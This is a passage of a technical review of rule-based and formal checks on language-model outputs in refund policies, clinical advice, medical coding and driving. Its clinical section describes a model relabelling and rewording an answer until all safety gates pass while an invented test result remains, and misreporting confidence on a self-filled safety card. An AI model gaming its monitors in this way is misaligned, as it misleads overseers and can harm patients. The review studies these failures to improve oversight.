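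The solver exposes conflicting rules, but a missing rule causes no conflict. If Air Canada's policy model had granted the fare to anyone with a death in the immediate family and left out the rule on completed travel, the chatbot's advice to Moffatt would have been "valid". Someone would have had to notice the omission, which gets harder as documents get longer. For a 274-page document, ARc produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

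AWS has since automated part of the repair. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one tool that works out what changes a policy model needs to pass the user's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer. These tools save effort but make the tests more important, because a policy model adjusted until it passes every test may still be wrong about situations nobody tested.

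### Errors in the translation

Even with perfect rules, ARc can approve a wrong answer if it mistranslates that answer. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study mistranslations that do not change the solver's verdict. Suppose a policy grants refunds for delays of five hours or more, and a model translates this as *more than* five hours. Both versions give the same verdict for a six-hour delay, so testing that case would not reveal the mistake. They differ only when the delay is exactly five hours.

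Singh and colleagues collected 950 translations by language models and used a solver to test whether each was logically equivalent to a reference translation. They found 260 that gave the right verdict but were not equivalent, then measured by AUROC how well different methods separated these from the correct translations. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, or chance level, because the verdicts were identical. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863, and a language model trained to judge whether a translation matches the problem scored 0.961.

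Agreement among translations is therefore useful evidence, but far from proof. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) applied semantic entropy to formulas, using a solver instead of a language model to group ten translations of each text. The correct translation was usually in the largest group when that group dominated, but it was often in the second-largest when the translations were more divided.

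ARc requires all three models to agree, which avoids most of the divided cases. This check cannot detect a misreading that all three models share, just as comparing samples misses an error that a model makes every time. Using different models makes shared misreadings rarer, but a phrase like "final expense" could mislead all of them in the same way.

### Facts outside the policy

A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy accepts doctors' notes and has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc may mark the claim valid.

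ARc also takes the customer's statements as premises. If a visitor claims to be over 65, the solver works out what follows from that but cannot check the visitor's age. Moffatt sent Air Canada a death certificate, and a person or another system would still have to check such a document. The verdict is that the answer is correct *if* the stated facts are true and the policy model is right.

### Checking the translation with a grammar

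In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test a translation into logic by translating the formula back into English and then into logic again, and using a solver to compare the two formulas. They applied this to two Texas legal codes, on transportation and on parks and wildlife. In Singh and colleagues' tests, however, a check based on back-translation scored only 0.578. If a model mistranslates a sentence, the formula and its English version may match each other but not the original.

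Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid this by taking the language model out of the check. Their program verifies translations into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". It works in three steps:

1. A parser analyzes the English sentence with a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and lists the possible readings.
2. Fixed rules convert each reading into a formula.
3. A solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

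"Every student read a book", for example, has two readings. Each student may have read a different book, or all of them may have read the same one. FOL-Proof certifies a formula that matches either reading. It rejects a formula only after searching all the readings it can handle and finding no match. If the search is incomplete or the sentence contains a construction the rules do not cover, it abstains.

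Clark and Katz paired 2,000 long sentences with formulas, half of them correct and half containing one deliberate error. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best LLM judge scored 74.4%, because it approved nearly all of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. The judges were small models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so this comparison shows little about how a frontier model would do.

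FOL-Proof was also used to control when a program that answers logic questions could respond: it had to certify the question and every premise first. The table compares this rule with using the first translation that runs.

| Benchmark | Share of all questions correct, no gate | Accuracy when it answers, no gate | Share of all questions correct, with gate | Accuracy when it answers, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
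| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

With the gate, every answer the program gave was correct, but it answered only about a quarter of the ProofWriter questions. A single uncertified premise was enough to block an answer.

When FOL-Proof checked translations that language models had written, it agreed with the reference formulas at least 99.7% of the time on all four benchmarks. On two of them, all its disagreements were wrong approvals, 52 in total. Clark and Katz trace these approvals to readings that the grammar allows but the benchmark does not. Some of these readings are reasonable, while others would be dangerous in a company policy. For example, FOL-Proof certified sentences of the form "Some A is not P" as meaning that *no* A is P, so "Some fares are not refundable" would mean that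 no fare is refundable.

Rejected translations were hard to repair. When a language model simply tried again, up to three times, it produced a certifiable formula in 4.8% of 500 cases. Giving the model a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%. Showing it the closest formulas that FOL-Proof had derived raised it to 62.6%, though the model then mainly has to copy the answer.

FOL-Proof covers only a limited range of English. Clark and Katz also had to write a separate set of conventions for each subject area, with help from a language model, and they refined these on cases from the benchmarks. FOL-Proof would probably abstain often on a real refund policy, with its exceptions and cross-references, but it could still be useful for the sentences it covers.

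### Exact checks for data, similarity scores for prose

Many documents contain too much ordinary prose for anyone to translate into logic. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) use logic where it fits and statistics elsewhere. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. The expert must keep case files confidential and cannot send them to a cloud service, so a small language model drafts the text on a local computer.

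Before the model writes anything, a rule-based checker tests whether the input is sufficient. To describe the damage, for instance, the model needs the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage. If the input doesn't meet this requirement, the system blocks the draft.

After the model has written a chapter, the system checks it against the input in two ways. For structured claims such as dates, amounts and serial numbers, the values must match exactly, but their format can differ. The system accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flags a serial number with one wrong character. For free text, it scores each statement's similarity to the source using five measures based on shared words and on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It gives a warning when a score is low.

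Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors in texts and ran 100 tests of each component:

| Component | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the input before drafting | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The exact comparison still missed 17% of the invented values, probably because the program must recognize a value in the text before comparing it. These detection rates also do not measure how often the system flags a correct statement.

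Similarity scores have a more basic weakness, since a false statement can closely resemble a true one. "You can apply after you travel" and "You cannot apply after you travel" share nearly all their words and concern the same subject. A similarity check might well have accepted the chatbot's advice to Moffatt, whereas under a logic rule the two sentences contradict each other. But a logic check requires somebody to have written a rule on the subject, and similarity scores can still flag an invented paragraph where no rule exists.

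The expert produced three reports with HAIMEDA and three comparable ones without it. With HAIMEDA, total working time was 30% lower. Writing took half as long and research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long.

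## Rule-based checks on a clinical language model

A hospital can write rules for how a language model behaves, such as not giving patients a drug dose or opening the wrong person's record, even though nobody can write all of medicine as rules the way a company can write its refund policy. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a checker for such rules on five models. With a simulated handover to a clinician, very few rule violations reached the user. But a physician who read 30 answers that the checker had approved judged five potentially harmful.

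### The five gates

With each answer, the model must fill in a "safety card" with seven fields. The fields are the type of action, the model's confidence, any missing information, whether the case needs a clinician, risk flags, the tools used, and the patient identifier used with those tools. Action types run from A0 to A7, with higher numbers for more specific advice. A2 is general education, A5 is a recommendation to seek care, A6 is a treatment recommendation, and A7 is a diagnosis.

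The checker has 15 fixed rules. One limits the number of repairs, and the other 14 belong to five gates, which run in this order:

1. The schema gate tests whether the card is in the correct format, with all seven fields.
2. The authority gate forbids diagnoses and treatment recommendations in answers to patients. It searches the text for doses, prescribing language and definite diagnoses that don't match the action type on the card. If the card recommends seeking care, the answer must contain one of 14 listed phrases to that effect.
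3. The completeness gate stops the model from recommending treatment when the card lists missing information. It also requires escalation when the model's confidence is low and the advice is fairly specific, a question or escalation when the input contradicts itself, and a note when the data may be out of date.
4. The tool gate compares the patient identifier in any tool call with that of the current patient. It also requires at least one source verified by a tool for every diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
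5. The metamorphic gate compares the model's behavior on two versions of a scenario. If someone removes a fact, the answer must not become more specific. If someone adds a contradiction, the model must not carry on as if the input were consistent. This gate works only when a second version exists, so in daily use a hospital would have to create one.

The checker immediately blocks any answer with a wrong patient identifier, because acting on the wrong patient's record can be irreversible. For most other violations, it sends the model repair instructions. After two failed repairs, it escalates the case.

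Most of the rules check the card, which the model fills in itself, so a model that wrongly reports high confidence and no missing information satisfies much of the completeness gate.

### An invented test result

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about knee pain. The model replies that last week's kidney test was normal, so the patient should take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. There was no kidney test, and ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease. On the card, the model labels the answer as general education and reports high confidence, no missing information and no tool use.

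The card is complete, so it passes the schema gate. The answer is labeled as general education but contains a dose, so the authority gate requests a repair. What the card reports passes the completeness gate. The tool gate can't run its check because there is no identifier to compare, and the metamorphic gate can't run because there is no second version of the question.

The model might relabel the answer as a treatment recommendation. The authority gate would then reject the answer because it goes to a patient, and the tool gate would reject it because it has no verified source. For the second repair, the model drops the dose and writes that last week's kidney test was normal and that ibuprofen is generally safe for people with healthy kidneys. This answer fits the label "general education", and all the gates accept it.

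The repair removed the dose but left the invented test result, because no rule compares the answer with the patient's chart. Boulanger's number check would also miss the test result, because the sentence no longer contains a number.

### Results with and without a clinician

Wu and colleagues ran each model in two settings. In the first, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every answer that the checker blocked or escalated, but no clinician took part. In the second, nobody could take over, so the researchers scored the model's original answer.

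The study used two sets of 200 scenarios. One set is synthetic, with 25 scenarios for each of eight kinds of harm, including missed emergencies, drug errors, invented information and demographic bias. Experts wrote ten cases for each kind, and GPT-5.2 produced variants. The other set comes from real hospital records.

The table shows the share of answers that broke a rule and the share that the checker delivered to the user. In each cell, the first figure is for the synthetic set and the second is for the set from hospital records. The checked models were allowed up to two repairs, with extra prompts guiding them back to the required format.

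| Model | Violations, no checker | Violations, checker and clinician | Violations, checker only | Answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% / 69.5% | 2.5% / 2.0% | 49.5% / 44.0% | 51.5% / 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% / 72.5% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 35.0% / 36.0% | 65.0% / 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% / 19.5% | 3.5% / 0.0% | 20.5% / 15.5% | 81.0% / 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 3.5% | 98.5% / 95.0% |
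| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% / 14.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 99.5% / 99.5% |

The highest violation rate for any model and method was 4.0% when a clinician was involved, although the paper's text gives the upper limit as 6%. Without a clinician, the rate ranged from 0% to about 50% when each model used the repair method that suited it best. Qwen's rate reached 79.5% with ordinary repair prompts.

The low rates with a clinician are largely due to the design, because the study counts violations of the checker's own rules and the system replaces any answer in which the checker finds one.

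Without a clinician, the high violation rates for Qwen, Llama and Meditron are identical to those from a stricter count that treats every answer the checker held back as a violation. That explains how Qwen could score worse with ordinary repair (79.5%) than with no checker at all (65.0%). The checker therefore did not clear about half of Qwen's answers at the 49.5% rate, but this figure doesn't measure how many would have harmed a patient.

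### Why malformed answers resist repair

On the synthetic set, 88 of Qwen's 200 safety cards were malformed. With ordinary repair prompts, only 5 of 103 attempts produced an answer the checker accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no malformed cards, and 21 of its 22 attempts succeeded.

If a valid card labels an answer containing a drug dose as general education, the checker can specify exactly what the model must change. If the checker can't read the card, it can't identify the intended type of action and can only prompt the model again for the format it has just failed to produce. The extra format prompts raised the share of Qwen's answers delivered to users from 21.5% to 51.5%.

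Bad formatting only partly explains this, however. On the set from hospital records, just 33 of Qwen's cards were malformed, yet only 6 of 64 repairs worked.

Llama 8B is an exception to Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a model's success at repair predicts how safe it is without a clinician. It succeeded in 21 of 22 repairs on the synthetic set, but its violation rate without a clinician was 34.5%, compared with 13.0% for Meditron, which succeeded in fewer than half of its repairs. The checker blocked 69 of Llama's 200 answers without attempting a repair. Only the rule on patient identifiers leads to a block, so Llama apparently gave the wrong identifier in about a third of the scenarios.

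Format errors also make the violation rate a poor measure of medical quality. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on 1,920 examples of correct safety behavior. This damaged the model's ability to write valid cards, although they report that its clinical reasoning remained intact. On a test of medical-record tasks, its violation rate without the checker rose from 12.7% to 51.0%. After they added 400 examples of correctly formatted cards, the rate fell to 4.7%.

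### The workload of escalation

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and a clinician needs five minutes for each one the checker holds back. At the escalation rates for the synthetic set, Qwen would require about 40 hours of clinician time a day and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about an hour and a quarter. Wu and colleagues think a service with enough staff could tolerate escalation rates of 20% to 30%, which rules out Qwen.

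The paper recommends the extra format prompts for every model, but the case for using them with models other than Qwen is weak. With the prompts, the checker held back 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on the synthetic set, up from 0.5% without them, and 5.0% on the other set, up from 1.5%.

Nobody measured how many of the withheld answers were good and failed only because of a badly formatted card, so it is unclear how much of the clinicians' work would be necessary.

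### Scenarios from three hospitals

Wu and colleagues then built 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at Emory University Hospital, Grady Memorial Hospital and the University of Colorado Hospital. They tested only two models on these scenarios, both versions of Llama 3.1. Without the checker, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, broke a rule in 24.9% of its answers. With ordinary repair and a clinician to take over, the rate was 0.0%, and the checker delivered 98.0% of the answers. Without a clinician, the rate was 2.4%.

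The smaller Llama also reached 0.0% with a clinician, but the checker delivered only about 36% of its answers. The 0.0% therefore doesn't show whether a model needs help rarely or most of the time.

The researchers made two further versions of the scenarios by removing important clinical data or adding text in which a clinician pressed the model to override its limits. The larger model's rate with a clinician stayed at 0.0%. The scenarios provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each encounter supplied four or five of them on average.

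### What the physician found

An emergency physician reviewed 50 results from the larger Llama model's run with ordinary repair. The checker had approved 30 of the answers and withheld the other 20. The physician saw the patient's details, the question and the final output, but not the checker's verdict.

Of the 30 approved answers, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful, 2 of them at a catastrophic level. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. All 5 were failures of clinical reasoning, which none of the 15 rules covers.

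The violation rate in this run was 0.0% under the checker's rules, but the physician judged that five of the 30 approved answers reviewed could have hurt a patient. If those 30 answers are typical, about 480 of the nearly 2,900 approved answers in the run were potentially harmful. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.3% to 33.6%, or about 210 to 970 answers. Even 210 harmful answers would be alarming for a system with a reported violation rate of zero, especially since doctors often follow wrong advice from a language model.

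Stricter use of the same 15 rules would not have helped. The rules limit what kind of advice the model may give and to whom, and advice based on a misread laboratory result can stay within those limits. To catch the misreading, a rule would have to specify what that result means for a patient with that history, which the 15 rules leave to the model.

Only one physician rated the answers, and even trained experts often disagree in such ratings. All 30 answers came from one 2024 model, and a stronger model would probably reason better. The physician didn't rate any unchecked answers, so we can't tell how much harm the checker prevented.

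The 20 cases held back are even less informative about the checker, because the physician saw only the fixed message in place of the model's answer. The physician rated all 20 as missing critical information and none as harmful, but the original answers may have been dangerous or good. The checker's recall and false-positive rate, as a physician would judge them, are therefore unknown.

A test on 1,000 difficult medical conversations written by physicians shows the same gap between following rules and giving good advice. Llama 8B had a violation rate of 0.0% with the checker and a clinician, but the answer quality scores in this test were between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1.

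### Medical codes from a closed list

Rule-based checks are stronger when every permissible answer is on a list. Hospitals record diagnoses for billing and statistics using codes from the International Classification of Diseases, or ICD-10. The code J18.9, for example, means pneumonia of an unspecified type. The US version has about 78,000 codes, and a program can look up any of them.

Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, describes a system in which a language model and a table of medical terms propose codes for a patient's notes. The system then asks five questions about each code:

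- Is it in the official codebook?
- Does the text support it?
- Does the text deny the condition, as in "no evidence of pulmonary embolism"?
- Does the patient have the condition now, or only a history of it?
- Does the code conflict with another one?

The first and last checks are exact lookups. The other three use word patterns and statistical similarity, so they can be wrong.

On 5,000 intensive care cases, the system assigned no codes that don't exist, while GPT-4 invented 9% of its codes even with its randomness set to zero. But the system's precision was only 88% in the results tables (the abstract gives 92%), so about 12% of its codes were real codes that didn't match the patient's record. The codebook lookup accepts these because it only checks that a code exists, just as a citation lookup accepts a real court ruling on the wrong subject.

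Some of the 12% may be errors in the reference answers, which Yu converted from an older set of codes. Precision was 93% on the quarter of cases where the conversion was exact.

Other figures in the paper contradict each other. It reports that GPT-4, run with more randomness, invented 18% of its codes and got 90% of them right, which is impossible because an invented code can't be right. In another test, it reports that switching off the check for denied conditions let through nonexistent codes at a rate of 8%, although the codebook lookup should have removed them all. The guarantee doesn't depend on these measurements, because a program that deletes every code missing from the codebook can't return a nonexistent code.

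The system's table of medical terms covers only 1,500 codes, mostly common ones. Yu has yet to extend it to the full codebook.

### Switching the rules on and off

When a checker has several rules, one of them may account for most of its effect. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this for software that generates artificial lung-cancer records, which researchers use to train other models because real records are confidential.

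Cancer staging is well suited to rule-based checks. Doctors describe a tumor by its size and local spread (T), the lymph nodes it has reached (N) and whether it has spread to distant organs (M). A fixed table converts the three values into a stage from I to IV. A record that reports distant spread (M1) must be stage IV, so a program can reject it if it lists any other stage.

The researchers applied three checks to records from three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and ClinicalCamel, a model adapted to clinical text. The first required a complete record in the right format. The second required at least one term from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and the third tested the staging.

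| Check | Records tested | Rejected | Source of the rejected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 512 | 148 | ClinicalCamel |
| Vocabulary | 364 | 24 | Llama 3.3 |
| Staging | 340 | 0 | – |

The staging check rejected no additional records here because it ran last. About 117 of ClinicalCamel's 192 records (61%) failed it, but the format check had already removed them all. If the staging check had run first, it would have rejected those 117, and the format check would have rejected only 31 more. Some of the 117 may merely have lacked a stage, since the staging check also rejects blanks. A different model might produce well-formed records with impossible stages, which only the staging check would catch. A developer who drops a rule because it never rejects anything is assuming that the model and the other rules will stay the same.

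Challa and colleagues also tested whether cleaner records make better training data. They trained versions of a small model on records generated with no checks, with one, two or all three checks, and with all three plus retrieval. They then tested how well each version read the T, N and M values from 737 real lung-cancer reports. None did better than always giving the most common value. The rules made the records valid but not noticeably more useful for this task, though with only one training run per version, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

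### Language models as authors of the rules

Writing clinical rules takes a lot of doctors' time, which is one reason to have a language model write them. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) compares rules written by eight models with a set written by experienced emergency, trauma and infectious-disease doctors for monitoring people with COVID-19. Two hospitals had used the doctors' rules, which label patients red for high risk, green for low risk, amber by default, and "uncertain" when data are missing.

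The researchers asked each model to write rules as a program, ran the programs on data from 109 patients, and compared the results with 3,277 ratings produced by the doctors' rules. When the researchers didn't specify which symptoms and measurements to use, many of the rules were about topics such as masks, curfews and hospital capacity. The few programs that could run on the patients' data agreed with the doctors' rules at most 26.4% of the time.

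When the prompt listed the right variables, average agreement ranged from 31.6% to 81.7%, depending on the model and prompt style. The best result came from Grok-4, which wrote a clinical protocol, then the monitoring rules, then the program.

Results varied widely between attempts, which the averages don't show. With the same series of prompts, GPT-3.5 produced one program that agreed with the doctors' rules 86.4% of the time and another that agreed 15.2% of the time, although the researchers had set its randomness to zero. A hospital that installed one of the ten drafts without testing it could easily get a bad one.

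The rules also failed to label incomplete data as "uncertain". In triage this can be dangerous, because a program may classify a patient as low risk when an oxygen reading is missing. Sivasothy and colleagues suggest defining "uncertain" in the prompt, which requires a doctor to anticipate the problem. They see the models' rules as a first draft for clinicians to correct. The models are no longer current, and the study measures agreement with one set of rules, not patient outcomes.

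### What the law requires of human review

As of December 2026, US device law exempts clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians have the opportunity to review its recommendations, but it imposes no general duty on them to do so. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued as guidance on January 29, says that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The software must also support their judgment without replacing it, and must not analyze medical images or signals. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, as does software for urgent decisions that leave no time for review. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions for exemption come from a statute. For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) published a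 discussion paper for comment in August. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed this duty. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the European Parliament, the duty will apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* places medical devices in the later group. The duties for medical devices could still change, because the amendment lets the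 European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

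## Checking a language model's driving decisions before the car acts

A hospital can hold back a doubtful answer until a clinician has read it, but a moving car must act in the meantime. A program can at least quickly calculate which choices would cause a crash. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), a car covers 10 meters during a half-second delay. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs another 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters, so it travels 35 meters before stopping. If a stopped car is 30 meters ahead and a language model proposes "keep going", the program rejects the proposal.

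By then it is too late to brake. The car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s and could avoid it only by steering around it. A checker therefore has to predict where each maneuver leads, and reject "keep going" while the car can still stop.

### From a maneuver to a formula

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes such a checker, called SanDRA. Software first gives a language model a written description of the road type, the weather, the car's speed, and the position and speed of each relevant vehicle nearby. The model replies with three maneuvers, ranked from best to worst. Each maneuver combines a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).

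A fixed table then turns each maneuver into a formula of temporal logic, a kind of logic that can express *when* something must be true. It has an operator G, for "always", and an operator F, for "eventually". In SanDRA they apply to the next few seconds, divided into short steps:

- "Accelerate" becomes G(a > 0.2), meaning that the acceleration exceeds 0.2 m/s² at every step.
- "Stay in lane" becomes G(in current lane).
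- "Stop" becomes FG(standstill), meaning that the car comes to a standstill at some step and stays there. F alone would allow it to stop and drive off again, while G alone would require it to be stationary already.

Because the model chooses from a short menu, this translation is a simple lookup and avoids the mistranslations that can occur when a model turns a refund policy into logic. Researchers had already done the harder work of formalizing the traffic rules. German law, for example, requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. As a formula, this is

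G(a vehicle is ahead → the gap exceeds d)

d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + vt

where v is the car's speed, b its braking and t its reaction time, and u and c are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. For a stopped vehicle, u is zero and the formula gives the 35 meters calculated above. If the vehicle ahead is also moving at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², 15 meters is enough. SanDRA joins each maneuver's formula to this rule, a speed limit and a ban on braking abruptly without reason.

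### Computing every position the car could reach

SanDRA then tests whether the car can satisfy the combined formula without a collision. For each step, it computes the reachable set, which contains every position and speed the car could have at that point if it followed the formula, stayed within its physical limits and avoided any space other vehicles might occupy.

For example, "keep going" lets the car speed up or slow down by at most 0.2 m/s². A car that starts at 20 m/s will have traveled between 19.9 and 20.1 meters after one second, and between 31.7 and 32.3 meters after 1.6 seconds. If a stopped car is 30 meters ahead, it blocks every position in that second range, so the set of reachable positions is empty and the maneuver fails. A maneuver passes if its set never becomes empty. The car uses the first maneuver on the model's list that passes, and a conventional planner can choose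 the exact path within the reachable sets.

Computing the exact set of states the car can reach during a maneuver is generally infeasible, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger set that contains it. An empty set therefore proves that the maneuver is impossible, but a non-empty set may contain only states that a real car could not reach. In that case, the planner would find no drivable path.

For such cases, SanDRA computes a fail-safe plan in parallel. The plan ends in a state the car can safely remain in indefinitely, such as a standstill or, on a highway, following the vehicle ahead under a cruise controller proven correct. The car switches to this plan if no maneuver passes or if the language model responds too late. The safety proof is inductive. If the car has a fail-safe plan now, and gives it up only for a maneuver that leaves it with another one, it will always have one.

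Lin and colleagues demonstrate the process on a German intersection. The car approached at 7.7 m/s, already braking, with the user command "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead would occupy all the remaining space. Its second choice, moving right at the same speed, would also have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in lane, passed the collision check but could not satisfy the traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. SanDRA therefore stopped the car using the fail-safe plan, which the rules accept as a reason for hard braking.

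### Results with recorded and simulated traffic

Lin and colleagues ran open-loop tests, in which the car's decisions do not affect what happens next. They removed one car from each of 800 recorded city scenes and asked a language model what that car should do. The model's first suggestion passed the check about nine times out of ten. When GPT-4o gave three suggestions, at least one passed in 99.8% of scenes on average. In these tests, the check left out the traffic rules because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

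The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 111 meters, and a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Even testing all 12 combinations of speed and lane was faster than waiting for a language model. As with Sudoku, the conventional program can find a valid answer faster on its own. The language model is useful for choosing among the safe maneuvers, for instance based on a passenger's wishes.

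The closed-loop test used a simulated highway where other vehicles reacted to the car. Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system that relies on a language model for its safety check. They also compared two ways of predicting traffic. One assumes that each vehicle will do the most likely thing, and the other allows for everything it could do within assumed limits. The table shows the results for heavy traffic on four lanes, with 30 six-second runs per system. Distances are averages over the runs without a collision.

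| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with no collision or rule violation (of 30) | Distance | Steps on the fail-safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, likely behavior | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely behavior and traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all possible behavior | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all possible behavior and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

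Allowing for all possible behavior prevented every collision in 180 runs across this setting and two others. Planning for likely behavior was not reliable. In lighter traffic, the version without traffic rules crashed in 5 of 30 runs, compared with 2 for DiLu.

Adding the traffic rules to the safest version reduced the distance traveled by about a fifth. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard to comply. That is also why even this version met all the requirements in only about 21 of 30 steps. The runs were short and started from only ten scenes, so they can't be used to estimate a crash rate for real roads. GPT-4o also made five decisions per simulated second, far more than it could make in real time.

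DiLu differs from SanDRA in more than its checker, and Lin and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with the checker switched off. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, tested their system with the checker on and off, but their checker is of a different kind. It is mainly a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will develop over about a second, and the system picks the version of a maneuver with the safest predicted outcome. Switching it on raised the share of trips that reached their destination from 30.2% to 51.1%. The collision rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, but that would be two fewer collisions in 1,000 trips and could easily be due to chance. A learned checker like this carries no guarantee because its predictions can be wrong too.

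### A correct check with an unseen car

SanDRA's guarantee also requires that other vehicles stay within the assumed limits, that the car brake and steer as the vehicle model predicts, and that the list of obstacles be complete and accurate. In the tests, that list came from recordings or the simulator. On the road, it would come from cameras and other sensors, whose data is usually interpreted by neural networks.

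Suppose the camera software misses a stopped car 30 meters ahead. The program then leaves the space that car occupies in the reachable set, so "keep going" passes the collision test. It also passes the safe-distance rule, because the rule applies only when a vehicle is ahead and the list contains none. The car hits the obstacle even though every calculation is correct. The fail-safe plan does not help, because nothing triggers it and SanDRA computes it from the same list.

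*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) warns that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can both invent traffic objects and miss real ones. An invented obstacle makes the checker reject a good maneuver, and the car brakes unnecessarily. A wrong distance can be just as dangerous as a missed object. If the software reports a stopped car at 40 meters when it is less than 35 meters away, the checker will wrongly treat a stopping distance of 35 meters as sufficient.

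In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) measured how much a simulated car's safety depends on perception. The car used conventional controllers, not a language model, to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Given exact positions, it was safe in all 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. When neural networks estimated the positions from camera images, it was safe in only 9, all in clear weather. The controllers had not changed, so the failures came from perception. The researchers had deliberately chosen extreme fog, rain and darkness for the other 45 combinations, so the failure rate is not typical of ordinary driving.

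Miao and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of situations that could have produced each camera reading, then act on the most dangerous one. If the reading is 40 meters but the true distance could be anything from 30 to 45, the controller assumes 30. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe cases safe and lengthened trips by only 2.8% on average. They prove that the method keeps the car safe if the range always includes the true situation. The range missed the true situation in the 12 remaining cases, and it included it 91.2% of the time on new test data. The proof now requires a reliable estimate of how wrong perception can be, instead of accurate perception.

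### Comparing camera and lidar

Another way to find a missed object is to compare sensors that fail in different ways. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that monitors an existing driving network and can compare the network's detected objects with data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software looks for detected objects with too few laser reflections, because these objects may not exist. It also looks for clusters of reflections above the ground that match no detected object, because the detector may have missed something there.

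When the detector and the lidar disagree, the software uses a vision-language model to help decide which is right. It sends the model a camera image with the location marked, and the model answers "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". The software changes the obstacle list only if the answer is confident, recent and still matches the object. Comparing the detector with the lidar cannot reveal an object that both miss, since there is no disagreement to trigger the check.

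A rule-based checker then scores each proposed path:

score = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L)/12

N is zero if the checker predicts a collision within a set time, normally 1.5 seconds for vehicles and 3 for pedestrians. D is zero if the path ends off the road, and P is zero if it brings the car too close to a pedestrian. T stands for time to collision, E for progress and L for lane keeping. A path needs a score of at least 0.43.

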